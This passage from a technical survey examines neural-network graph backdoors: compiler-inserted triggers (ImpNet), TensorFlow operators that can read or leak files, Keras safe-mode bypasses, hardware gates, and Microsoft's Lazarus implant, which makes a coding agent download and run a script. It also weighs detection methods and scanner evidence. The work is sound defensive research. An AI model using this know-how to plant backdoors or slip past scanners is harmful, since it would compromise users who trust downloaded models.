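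The 100% for the graph backdoor was predictable because fine-tuning could not have changed either step of the edited code. The code compares the corner pixels with fixed values, then replaces the model's scores with 100 and −100 after the last trainable layer. The test confirms that the code works as intended, but it gives little information about backdoors that depend on trained weights.

The comparison also favours the graph backdoor because the weight backdoor was a poor one. It lowered ordinary accuracy by more than nine percentage points and worked on fewer than three quarters of the marked pictures. In Bober-Irizar's experiment, BadNets barely lowered ordinary accuracy and reduced accuracy on marked pictures to chance. A better weight backdoor might last longer. HiddenLayer, which sells a scanner that detects this kind of edit, tested only one small model with a short training run,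 and did not retrain it from scratch.

HiddenLayer also converted the edited PyTorch model to ONNX, and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution on its graphics processors. The backdoor worked after each conversion, as it should if the converter correctly preserves what the model computes. A converter may merge or rearrange nodes, but it can't discard the detector as unused, because the output depends on it.

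Conversion can still break a trigger that relies on exact numbers. Developers often convert models to 16-bit numbers to save memory, and the usual 16-bit format cannot represent odd whole numbers above 2,048. Ma and colleagues' nearly invisible trigger depends on telling odd numbers from even ones, and it would no longer work because most of those numbers would be above 2,048. HiddenLayer's red square would not have this problem, because the code detects it by the values 1 and 0.

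### Vulnerable architectures found by automated search

Developers sometimes use neural architecture search, in which a program chooses an architecture by trying many combinations of layers. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, used this method to look for architectures that are unusually easy to attack. The attacker publishes such an architecture without inserting a detector, and the victim trains it on clean data. The attacker uses a separate trained network to generate a different trigger for each picture.

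The search covered 15,625 architectures made from five simple operations. Training every candidate would have taken too long, so the program used untrained networks to estimate how easily a trigger generator could learn to fool each one. The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for the architecture the search found and for an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Stage | Architecture from the search | ResNet-18 |
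|---|---|---|
| After the first training | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 74.4% | 53.9% |
| After retraining from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% |

The chosen architecture makes the attack more durable, but the ResNet-18 column shows that the attack also works on a design nobody had tampered with, so much of its success comes from the trigger generator. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the chosen architecture's advantage after retraining was only about five percentage points (49.5% against 44.4%). The attack exploits something closer to a general weakness than to a hidden rule, and it is much less reliable than a fixed detector. Pang and colleagues raised the success rate to nearly 100% by also poisoning as little as 0.01% of the fine-tuning data, but the attacker then needs access to that data.

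Bober-Irizar and colleagues had less success with their own search, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The architectures it found performed slightly worse with the trigger present, but the difference was too small to matter, and fine-tuning removed it within a few epochs. The only exceptions were triggers that could not occur in a normal picture, such as negative pixel values. They thought their search method could not express the connections a detector needs.

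### Moving the weights to a clean graph

A user who has a trusted copy of the architecture's code can remove a graph backdoor without finding it. The user loads only the weights from the suspect file into the trusted code and exports a new graph, which doesn't include the attacker's nodes and edges.

Langford's experiments suggest that when the detector is exact, the trained weights work equally well in a clean version of the architecture. The weights were identical whether or not the backdoor was present during training. With the checkerboard design, the network learned to tolerate the detector's false signals, so its weights might perform slightly worse without them. Some further training on clean data would probably correct this.

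PyTorch makes the transfer fairly simple for models that come with a state dictionary, since it matches each tensor to the code by name and shape. By default, it also reports an error if the file contains weights the code does not expect, which could reveal a detector with its own trained network. The transfer is harder from an ONNX file because exporters often rename tensors and merge neighbouring layers, so the stored weights may no longer correspond to those in the original code.

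The method fails if the code also comes from the attacker. Some model repositories supply their own Python files alongside the weights, and a user who loads the weights with those files brings back any edit they contain. The method also doesn't help against a weight backdoor, which moves to the new graph with the weights. Fine-tuning on clean data after the transfer would weaken many weight backdoors, but the user would have no simple way to confirm it had worked.

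## Can a graph do more than change the model's answers?

The edits described so far, such as HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor, change only the numbers the model computes. Some graphs can also read files on the computer that runs them, write to its disk or contact another machine. A graph can do these things only if its runtime provides operators for them.

### Operators with side effects

Gemm, Relu and most other operators take in arrays, return arrays and change nothing else. An operator has a side effect if it also reads or changes something outside the model, such as a file. Let σ stand for everything outside the model that a program could reach, including files and network connections. An operator then has one of two forms:

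```
Without side effects:   y = f(x)
With side effects:      (y, σ′) = g(x, σ)
```

If no node in a graph has a side effect, the whole graph has none either, because combining functions without side effects produces another function without side effects. An attacker limited to such nodes can make the toy payment classifier approve a fraudulent payment, but cannot use them to open the customer list on the same disk. This guarantee no longer holds if even one node has a side effect.

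The argument assumes that the runtime implements every operator correctly. A flaw in an operator's code, such as a write past the end of an array, could let a graph do things that its nodes do not describe. Even a graph without side effects can use up the computer's memory or run a loop for so long that a server stops responding.

### What a TensorFlow graph can reach

TensorFlow has operators with side effects because developers use its graphs for more than arithmetic. A graph can load training examples, fill a vocabulary table from a text file, save tensors to disk and pass data between machines. Many of these operators remain in the saved model and execute with the permissions of the person who runs the model.

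TensorFlow's security guidance describes models as programs and warns that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". It advises anyone who loads an untrusted GraphDef or SavedModel to assume that the file can make TensorFlow execute arbitrary code. TensorFlow's basic server for distributed computing runs any graph sent to it over the network, without checks, so the guidance says to use it only on internal networks.

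JFrog, a software-security company, warns in *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* that two of the operators, ReadFile and WriteFile, could leak data or overwrite files. Nabeel and Starov (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found several other operators in TensorFlow 2.18 that access files or the network while doing a different job.

| Operator | Ordinary job | Access it gives |
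|---|---|---|
| FixedLengthRecordDatasetV2 | Builds a dataset from a file | Reads files |
| InitializeTableFromTextFile | Fills a lookup table | Reads files |
| SaveSlices | Stores tensors | Writes files |
| PrintV2 | Prints messages | Adds text to files |
| DebugIdentity | Helps developers find errors | Sends data to another computer |

These operators have legitimate uses, so finding one doesn't prove that someone tampered with the graph. A text model may need to read its vocabulary from the assets directory. A reviewer has to check which file the node opens and where its output goes. None of the operators in the table starts a program directly, but computers run some files automatically, so an attacker who can write to any file may also be able to run code.

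Changing stored values can redirect an operator already in the graph. In an example from TensorFlow, a model builds a file path from a stored string. Altering that string in a checkpoint, a file of saved values, changes which file the model opens without editing any node. If the graph had no file operators, the same change could affect only the model's output.

### The search for hidden capabilities

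Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic search of this kind in *My model is malware to you*, which examined TensorFlow 2.15.0. A TensorFlow function is useful to this kind of attacker only if it remains in the model after saving, so the team developed one method to find these "persistent" functions and another that used large language models to classify what each could do.

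Researchers identified 1,083 persistent TensorFlow functions, meaning functions that can remain in a saved model. Their five main capabilities include file access and network messaging. The researchers used 20 of the functions to build four attacks, which leaked a file, exposed the victim's network address, executed arbitrary code and gave the attacker command-line access. A persistent function can be harmless, so 1,083 is not a count of dangerous functions.

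Zhu and colleagues tested four attacks against the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, another site for sharing models, and against ModelScan, a scanning program. None of the three detected any of the attacks. Four attacks are too few to estimate how often scanners fail, but they do show that scanners can miss this kind of attack. Nabeel and Starov attribute this to scanners checking for a list of known dangerous functions without working out what other functions can do. An operator for printing or debugging would not be on such a list unless somebody had noticed that it can also write a file or send data.

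Nabeel and Starov used a language model to search the source code of version 2.18.0 for functions that read or write files, or send or receive data. They checked the results by hand, partly because the language model could not always write working examples. They found that the capabilities were still there in this version, which was released after the one Zhu's team had examined.

Zhu and colleagues reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and wrote that they were working with them to address the problems. TensorFlow itself seems unlikely to change, because its guidance considers running an untrusted model unsafe and doesn't treat problems that arise in unsafe uses as vulnerabilities. Removing the operators would also break legitimate models that need them. The guidance instead advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, and adds that there are currently no good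 ways to detect malicious ones.

### Why ONNX is narrower

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the main ways of sharing a complete model. They judge arbitrary code execution unlikely in ONNX, because its graphs use a limited set of predefined operators. The developers of scikit-learn, a popular Python machine-learning library, call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models. That is a fair description of the risk to the computer, but an ONNX graph can still change the model's answers. HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor, an ONNX graph, does this without access to files or the network.

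Custom operators are one exception. The ONNX file contains only the operator's name, inputs and settings, and the code that implements it is in a library that the application must load separately. That library is ordinary software and can do whatever the user's account permits. An attacker therefore has to persuade the victim to install the library as well as the model, which may not be hard if the instructions list it as required. A company that accepts ONNX files from outside can refuse any that need custom operators, or review the library as it would any other program.

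The external files that hold large constants are another exception. If the program loading the model accepted any path, a constant could refer to a private document elsewhere on the disk. The document's bytes would enter the graph as numbers, and ordinary operators could copy them into the model's output. To prevent this, the program has to reject paths that lead outside the model's folder, including through links. A review of the nodes alone would miss the problem because the operators are harmless.

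### Code that runs when a file is opened

Pickle files can cause the same damage without using the graph. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these instructions can tell Python to call a function. An attacker can choose a function that runs a command, and Python calls it while loading the file, before the model receives any input. Even loading a malicious pickle file just to inspect the model runs the attacker's code, whereas a SavedModel can be read as data without executing its nodes.

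PyTorch can restrict a pickle file to creating only tensors and a few simple types, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that the user then has to trust whoever supplies the architecture's code.

Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, works closely with TensorFlow and has a similar problem with its Lambda layers. A Lambda layer lets a developer use a custom Python function as a layer, and some Keras files store that function as compiled Python code. JFrog describes how an attacker could put code in such a layer that runs when a victim loads the model. Keras introduced a "safe mode" that blocks this code, but researchers then found several ways around it.

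| Advisory | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | A model's settings could name almost any Python function as a layer, and Keras would call it | Keras 3.9 allowed imports only from trusted modules |
| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | The settings could call Keras's own internal functions, including the one that turns safe mode off | Keras added stricter checks and blocked several internal functions |
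| CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored safe mode for models in its older HDF5 format | Keras 3.11.3 applied safe mode to that format |

The newer Keras format describes the model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. JSON contains no executable code, but the loader looked up the names it found there and called the matching functions. A text-based format is therefore safe only if the loader restricts which functions the text can refer to. When Digregorio's team reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security staff replied that they "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", but the Keras developers fixed the problem.

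*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, describes a case that combines the two kinds of attack. A Keras layer called TFSMLayer loads a separate TensorFlow SavedModel. Safe mode did not stop this, so a Keras file without any Lambda layers could load a graph that reads or writes files. The Keras team confirmed the problem, which it already knew about.

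### What a sandbox can stop

A sandbox limits which files a program can use and which computers it can contact. It works on TensorFlow operators, pickle files and Lambda layers because all of them need a system call, which is a request to the operating system, to open a file or make a network connection. The operating system can refuse that request.

Digregorio and colleagues built a monitor that records these calls while a program loads or runs a model, and reports any that are not on a list of expected actions. To make the lists, they ran 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Each list covered one task in one library, such as loading a model in PyTorch, and needed only 4 to 21 entries. The monitor detected all 31 test attacks, including the four by Zhu's team. The short lists suggest that a strict sandbox would rarely interfere with a harmless model, although it could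 interfere with models that need unusual extra software.

A monitor detects only what happens during the test. If a file operator runs only when a trigger is present, and nobody supplies the trigger, the monitor will miss it. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the monitor against attackers who try to avoid detection. A sandbox that stays in place after the model is deployed does not have this weakness, because it can block the system call whenever the trigger arrives.

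Neither tool can detect a wrong answer. Matrix multiplication and adding 100 to a score make no system calls, so a model with HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor can make the same system calls as the original. Digregorio and colleagues deliberately leave attacks on a model's predictions out of their study. The table assumes a sandbox that has no network access and contains only the files the model needs.

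| What the edited graph does | Does the sandbox stop it? |
|---|---|
| Reads a private file elsewhere on the computer | Yes |
| Sends data to the attacker's server | Yes |
| Labels a picture "tench" when it contains a red pixel | No |
| Copies one customer's answer to another in the same batch | No |
| Changes a web address in a tool call | No, if a program outside the sandbox carries out the call |

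The last row describes Divyanshu's backdoor in Phi-4. Sandboxing only the model would not have prevented it, so the tool needs its own restrictions.

A malicious graph can also leak data from a sandbox through the model's answers. A TensorFlow graph could read any file inside the sandbox and put the contents in its output, where an attacker using the service as a customer could collect them. Passwords and other customers' records therefore should not be kept in the sandbox. If one server runs models from several companies in the same sandbox, a malicious model might also reach another company's data. TensorFlow leaves the server's operators responsible for keeping the models apart.

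## Who is in a position to alter the graph, and has it happened?

A developer writes a network's architecture as code, trains the network and saves it to a file. Someone often then converts the file to another format and compiles it for the device that will run it. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps this route and marks 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, including the training data and the operating system. The table lists six positions from which an attacker could change the graph or the way it runs.

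| Position | Who could use it | What they need | Where the change first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published architecture code | The author or a contributor | Write access, or a reviewer who accepts the change | The source code |
| Uploaded model file | The uploader, or someone who takes over the account | Write access to the repository | The uploaded file |
| Converter | Whoever maintains the tool or converts models for others | Control of the tool or its output | The converted file |
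| Compiler | Its supplier, a contributor or a compilation service | Control of part of the compiler | The compiled model |
| Runtime extension | The publisher of an add-on | A user who installs it | The running program |
| Chip | A design firm or manufacturer | Access to the chip's design | The chip |

A graph edit normally carries over to every later form of the model and leaves the earlier forms unchanged. If a contributor adds nodes in the architecture code, they appear in the source, the exported file and the compiled model. If a converter adds them, a reviewer who reads the source code will not find them. Checking the last form covers the most points at which someone could have edited the graph, but that form is the hardest to read because a few lines of Python can become thousands of machine instructions.

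The uploaded file is probably the easiest target. Anyone can publish an edited copy of a popular model, although victims must choose the copy over the original. An attacker who took over the original developer's account would reach more people. Unlike the later steps, this one has an automatic check. Hugging Face scans the files in its public repositories with Guardian, a tool from the security company Protect AI.

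An attacker who alters a converter could affect every model that passes through it. Many people also download models that a third party has converted, so they have to trust that third party as well as the developer. An attacker can also edit the finished model without interfering in any of these steps, as DeepPayload did with models inside phone apps.

### A compiler that adds the backdoor

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, could add a backdoor to other software. His altered compiler recognised the source code of the login program and made the compiled version accept a secret password. It also recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both tricks into the new copy. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of either program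 would find nothing wrong, but the compiled programs would still contain the backdoor.

ImpNet applies the first half of this idea to neural networks. Clifford's team altered TVM, a widely used machine-learning compiler, so that it adds a detector and a gate while compiling a model. The developer's code, training data and weights are clean, and the detector and gate exist only in the compiled model.

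Unlike Thompson's attack, ImpNet does not copy itself into new compilers. TVM compiles neural networks, not its own source code, so rebuilding TVM from clean source with a clean ordinary compiler would remove the attack.

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to reach a victim:

- **A compiled model.** The attacker distributes a model that is ready to run, as most phone apps already do.
- **A compiled compiler.** The attacker supplies the compiler as a finished program, or runs an online compilation service, and the user cannot inspect the source code.
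- **A contribution to an existing compiler.** The attacker offers support for new hardware, or a way to make models faster, and hides the insertion code in it.

The third route depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review contributions. Automatic code checkers look for faults such as memory errors. ImpNet has no such faults, so a person would have to notice that the new code changes what the model computes.

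Clifford's team inserted a backdoor that uses an arithmetic gate into TVM's intermediate representation, before the compiler turned the graph into lower-level code. TVM can leave the top level of the graph in a readable file or compile the whole model into a single library of machine code. The team chose the library because a reviewer would find it much harder to recover the graph from machine code.

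### ImpNet's trigger and results

ImpNet's detector looks for a value that recurs in a fixed pattern. Suppose the pattern is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 marks a position that must contain the repeated value and 0 a position that must not. A text triggers the backdoor if "and" is its first, fourth and sixth token and appears nowhere between them. The pattern can start anywhere in the text and works with any repeated token, so the attacker can use a different word each time.

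In the published example, a classifier that detects harmful text fails to flag a threat to blow up buses because the word "and" recurs at the right intervals. The pattern has seven gaps of up to 9 tokens each, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, combinations. The researchers searched Wikipedia for their chosen combination and found no match, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to trigger this failure.

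A deliberate search is more feasible. A defender who knew the scheme, the number of gaps and their maximum length could try all 4.8 million combinations in about 80 minutes at 1,000 texts per second, so this trigger is safe only from defenders who don't know how it works.

The image trigger is far harder to guess. It is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each with three colour values. Each colour has a base value repeated across the patch, and each pixel's value for that colour either equals the base or differs from it by one step. That allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many for any computer to try, and the differences are too small for a person to see. But the detector needs exact values, so compressing the picture as a JPEG or adding random noise could stop it from recognising the trigger.

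As expected of an exact rule, ImpNet's attacks succeeded 100% of the time on both images and text, and did not lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. Two earlier image attacks have the same average figures in Clifford and colleagues' comparison, although the paper presents ImpNet's scores as an advance on earlier backdoors. ImpNet's advantage is that it enters the model after the developer has finished checking the code and weights.

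To see whether someone could find the backdoor in the compiled model, the researchers examined an infected copy of BERT with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into something closer to source code. The top level of the program looked the same as it had before the infection. In a model with tens of thousands of lines, one function of roughly 12,000 lines had grown by about 600. That function now called three extra functions, one of which had "sliding window" in its name.

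Someone who already knew about ImpNet might notice those names, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove them. In the same file, 114 other functions already lacked names, so Ghidra had generated names for them. The researchers concluded that finding the backdoor this way is impractical without knowing exactly what to look for. Comparing the file with a clean compiled copy would make it easier, but someone who downloads a compiled model usually doesn't have one.

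They also designed a version with no ordinary gate. Two parts of the program would write to the same place in memory, one writing the model's answer and the other the attacker's. The trigger would slow the second part so that it wrote last. They could not make this work because TVM ran the two parts one after the other.

Compiling each layer separately might block ImpNet, because the compiler would never handle the model's input and its final output together. But the attacker could make each layer copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output, where the next layer's detector could find it.

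### Below the compiler

Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) showed in *(A)iSpy* that a malicious extension to a runtime such as ONNX Runtime can read and alter a model's data while the model runs. Checks of datasets and model files do not cover such extensions.

An attacker can also move the condition into the chip. Researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida did this with HAMLOCK, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. They change the weights of up to three neurons to make a detector, which produces unusually high values when the trigger is present. One small circuit in the chip, the gate, checks for those values, and a second, the payload, adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class.

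HAMLOCK changes a few weights, so it is not purely a graph backdoor. But it shows the limits of inspecting a graph, since no node in the model file compares anything or switches to another answer. Without the altered chip, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images. With it, the simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify all of them on four datasets, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most a few percentage points.

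The two circuits add about 0.1% to the chip's area, which is hard to distinguish from normal manufacturing differences. However, the attacker needs much more access than someone who uploads a file. They must be able to alter the chip's design or manufacture and know the model's weights and layout. A company that sends its model to an outside manufacturer could give that manufacturer both the access and the knowledge.

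### What Guardian's 352,000 findings include

All of these attacks come from researchers. The most widely cited evidence from real repositories comes from Protect AI's scanner, Guardian. *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories. It had raised about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models, an average of about seven per affected model.

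Protect AI gives only a total, which also covers other threats such as malicious pickle files, so readers can't tell from these figures how many findings concerned graph backdoors. Guardian flags any model that can execute arbitrary code, whether or not the code appears harmful. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models with a different tool, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, but that count doesn't measure graph backdoors either.

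Protect AI's 2025 post has a section headed "Identified additional architectural backdoors", but the sentence under that heading describes only extending the scanner from ONNX to formats such as TensorFlow. Childress and colleagues quote the heading in their survey as evidence that the new detectors had found more backdoors in both ONNX and TensorFlow.

Their survey also contradicts itself on whether anyone has confirmed a case. It calls Protect AI's findings the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors that attackers added during conversion or saving. Elsewhere it acknowledges that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the suspicious branches, and treats them as unconfirmed.

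The cautious version is correct. For the confirmed cases, Childress and colleagues cite Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats*, which explains one of the scanner's rules. Palo Alto Networks' fuller copy describes architectural backdoors in general terms and names no affected model, trigger or incident. Its one example, a bank whose model misreads cheques, is hypothetical. The page for the corresponding TensorFlow rule, *PAIT TF 200*, is just as general.

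These pages may have contributed to the confusion. They state that a model that fails the check "contains an architectural backdoor", but the scan results label such models only "suspicious".

### The SoccerTwos files

The survey's one named example is SoccerTwos.onnx, a model that plays a simple football game. It comes from ML-Agents, a toolkit for training game-playing models in the Unity engine. Childress and colleagues don't identify the repository, but a flagged file with the same name is in *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*, a repository owned by ThomasSimonini, who worked for Hugging Face.

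The word "Bad" in the name probably refers to how poorly the model plays rather than to tampering. Another user, adrian-nf, has a repository with almost the same name, *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-bad*, which contains models numbered 34,564 and 62,706. ML-Agents normally numbers saved models by training step, and other SoccerTwos models have numbers in the millions, so these two had very little training.

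Many people's SoccerTwos models have the same flag. The adrian-nf repository has two suspicious files, haidlir's *SoccerTwos1-PPO* has three, evgeniypark's *poca-SoccerTwos* has four, and Liapunov's *poca-SoccerTwos* and Farseer-W's *SoccerTwos_2* have five each. The flag also appears on models for two other ML-Agents games, in Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*.

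These users probably all used the same export code, which writes a structure that matches the scanner's rule. It is very unlikely that they all independently planted backdoors in game-playing models. Hugging Face marks the PyTorch files next to the flagged ones as safe, but this adds little evidence because those files contain weights and no graph for the rule to examine.

Ordinary export code could easily produce such a structure. In many games some moves are temporarily impossible, so the game sends the model a mask m, with 1 for each move that is allowed and 0 for each that isn't. A common way to apply the mask to the model's scores z is:

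```
z2 = z × m − 100,000,000 × (1 − m)
```

With scores of (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) and a mask of (1, 0, 1), the result is (2.0, −100,000,000, 0.3), so the model can't choose the second move. The gate of a graph backdoor uses the same arithmetic. The mask also goes almost directly from the input to the output, and Palo Alto Networks' rule page describes a backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output".

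ML-Agents supports masks of this kind, so they are a plausible cause of the flags. This is unconfirmed because Protect AI has not published which nodes in the SoccerTwos files matched its rule. An attacker who had altered the ML-Agents exporter could also cause flags on many unrelated users' models. But nobody has shown such a change or a trigger for any of these files, and masks could explain the flags without either.

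In another case, a user asked in hugging-joe's *security warning on model.onnx* about a flagged text model from a group called Minish Lab. The developers replied that they believed the warning was a false positive, probably set off by the model's unusual way of processing its input, and linked to their export code. Developers have a reason to defend their own model, but anyone can read this code and repeat the export.

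The rule was still producing flags in July 2026, when a scan marked a model in Nvidia's own account as suspicious, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*. The record does not identify a trigger or the nodes that caused the flag, so it is no more informative than the SoccerTwos flags.

### No confirmed attack so far

As of early October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using a graph backdoor against a real victim. Confirming one would require identifying the added nodes, demonstrating a trigger, and showing that someone added the nodes on purpose.

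Childress and colleagues also list several real-world incidents, but none of them meets this standard. One is the TrojAI benchmark, whose organisers supplied models with hidden branches to test detection methods. Another is the malicious package that reached users of an early-release version of PyTorch in December 2022. It stole data from their computers and did not alter any graphs, but it showed that attackers can get into the software developers use to build models.

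At least one sample, zm1990s's *Insecure-Model-Examples / backdoor.onnx*, is available for download. The files in its repository are labelled as examples of insecure models, so the sample is a demonstration and not an attack.

Attackers have used simpler methods than editing the graph. ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face that relied on pickle code. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual format, which is probably why Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed them. Jaushin Lee, the chief executive of Zentera Systems, said in an August 2026 interview with Help Net Security (*AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first*) that most incidents involve developers' everyday tools and public software packages. He said manipulated model weights remain mostly in research and conference demonstrations, and he didn't discuss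 graph edits.

Most of this evidence comes from HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Palo Alto Networks, JFrog and ReversingLabs, which all sell security products and benefit from alarming totals. Lee's company sells a different kind of protection, so he has a reason to direct attention elsewhere. Competitors can expose weaknesses in these claims, but they also make new claims to promote their own products. JFrog, for example, advertises that its scanner removes 96% of the false positives that rival scanners raise on Hugging Face, a figure that covers all kinds of threat.

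The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened. A victim of a working graph backdoor would see an ordinary wrong answer, and neural networks give many of those without tampering. To find the backdoor, someone would have to suspect the graph and inspect the form of the model that contained the edit, which in ImpNet's case is the compiled program. Still, an attacker who wants to steal files or passwords can use a pickle file or a malicious package instead. A graph backdoor is more useful to someone who wants a particular model to make a particular mistake, and fewer attackers probably want that.

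## Can inspecting the graph find the edit, and does analysing the weights do better?

Analysing a network's weights cannot reveal a backdoor that exists only in its graph, although most research on finding backdoors examines either weights or behaviour. In the toy payment classifier, W1, B1, W2 and B2 contain the same numbers before and after either graph edit. A checksum of these numbers, a short code that changes if the data change, is therefore the same for all three versions, and a number-by-number comparison shows no difference.

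A more sophisticated analysis has the same limit. Let G be the original graph, G′ the edited graph, W the weights, and D any detector that examines only W.

```
Clean model    (G, W):    verdict D(W)
Edited model   (G′, W):   verdict D(W)
```

If detector D examines only the weights, it must give the same result for a clean model and for a copy with an edited graph, because their weights are identical. If D wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will flag the same 5% after someone edits their graphs, so a flag is not evidence of an edit. Likewise, a check that examines only the graph cannot distinguish a clean model from one with a weight backdoor, because the two graphs are identical.

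Graph backdoors that add tensors are a partial exception. DeepPayload adds a small trained network, and Briglia and colleagues store a steering vector as an extra tensor in the state dictionary. A comparison that lists every tensor in the file would show these additions, but one that checks only the expected tensors would miss them. Some designs by Langford and colleagues use only operators, so they add no tensors.

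### Backdoors that leave the graph clean

Detecting an attack such as Lazarus requires weight analysis, because Lazarus changes weights and leaves every node and edge alone. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, changing fewer than ten neurons was enough. A neuron is a unit of the network with its own list of weights. The Microsoft researchers who developed Lazarus chose neurons that rarely become active in ordinary use. One edited neuron can force the model to output a particular token, so a chain of them can produce a whole command.

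TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, changed ten neurons in an eight-billion-parameter model and then asked it to repair a server program. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the model issued a command to download and run an outside script. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

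Comparing the edited weights with the originals exposes the change at once if the two files are supposed to be identical. The change is harder to find if the edited file is also a fine-tuned version of the original, because fine-tuning alters nearly every weight. Microsoft advises looking at how the changes are distributed, since an implant makes large changes to a few neurons.

| Cause of the change | Neurons changed | Size of each change | Sum of squared changes | Largest change |
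|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 400,000 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.01 |
| Implant | 10 | 2 | 40 | 2 |

The total change is the same in both cases, but the largest change to any one neuron differs by a factor of 200.

Microsoft also found that AI agents can spot the edited neurons when asked to look. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's head of security, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for this method. He added that catching experimental edits does not show the method would work against an attacker who plans for it. Papailiopoulos himself says reliable detection requires the original weights.

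Without the originals, an analyst has to look for traces that backdoors tend to leave. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for such traces. The Hacker News (2026) reports that poisoned models tend to reveal memorised pieces of their poisoning data, and that when the trigger is in the prompt, their attention concentrates on it in a recognisable pattern and their output becomes much less random. A graph backdoor has no poisoning data to memorise, and the part that detects the trigger can read the token numbers directly, without using the model's attention. The output might still become less random if the payload forces a fixed sentence, but only when the trigger is in the prompt.

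### What TrojAI tested

The largest public effort to compare detection methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models for which the analysts had reference models, but on large models the oddities became too weak to distinguish from chance. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor, needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

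These results mainly concern backdoors that training puts into the weights. Childress and colleagues state in their survey that Round 15 of TrojAI, in 2024, was the first to test graph-level backdoors. The programme's final report has a section on architecture backdoors in its chapter on test methods, so the organisers did consider them. But the report's summary of findings gives no detection rate for graph backdoors and does not mention such a round. The survey's account is therefore unconfirmed, and TrojAI's success with trigger inversion is not evidence that the method finds graph edits.

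### Reading a graph without a trusted copy

A graph is far smaller than the weights it uses. Google's Gemma-2B has more than 4,000 operators but about two billion parameters, so a person or program can examine every node. But it is difficult to tell which nodes don't belong without a reference graph.

The simplest approach is to draw the graph. Palo Alto Networks' *Architectural Backdoors* recommends using Netron to do this for models that the company's scanner has flagged. In a small classifier, a separate path from input to output appears as a line running around the main column of layers. Larger graphs contain many such lines for ordinary reasons. Langford and colleagues show a clean YOLOv5 object detector in which one part looks very much like a backdoor. An edit split into fragments is even harder to see, because no single line connects the trigger to the payload.

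Langford and colleagues point out that torchviz, another drawing tool, shows only components with parameters, so it hides most graph backdoors. PyTorch's printed summary of one of their backdoored models also lists only ordinary layers. They recommend checking the compiled graph after all optimisation, even though it is hard to read.

A program can search the graph for If, Where and comparison nodes, which would find the If node in HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor. But it would also flag many ordinary language models and object detectors, and it would miss a gate built from arithmetic operations. Langford and colleagues found that the number of ways to build a logic gate grows exponentially with the number of operations, so a list of forbidden combinations could never be complete.

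They suggest a broader rule that rejects long runs of operators without weights, because an exact detector usually needs many such steps. The rule would also reject Mish, a legitimate activation function that computes x × tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)) from several simple operations. A company that uses only a few known architectures could list such exceptions, but a public site that accepts any architecture would have to keep extending the list.

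NAND gates can represent any logical formula, so deciding whether some input makes a detector output 1 is as hard as deciding whether any values of a formula's variables make it true. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case quickly. A program can answer the question for many graphs, but an attacker can choose a difficult one.

An architectural backdoor needs a direct path from input to output, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that this path makes detection possible. One way to look for it is to delete every node that reads trained weights, then check whether any route from input to output remains.

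| Graph | Route left after deleting nodes with trained weights |
|---|---|
| Toy payment classifier | None, because both Gemm nodes disappear |
| Three-class model with a backdoor | Input → detector → multiplication → addition → ArgMax |

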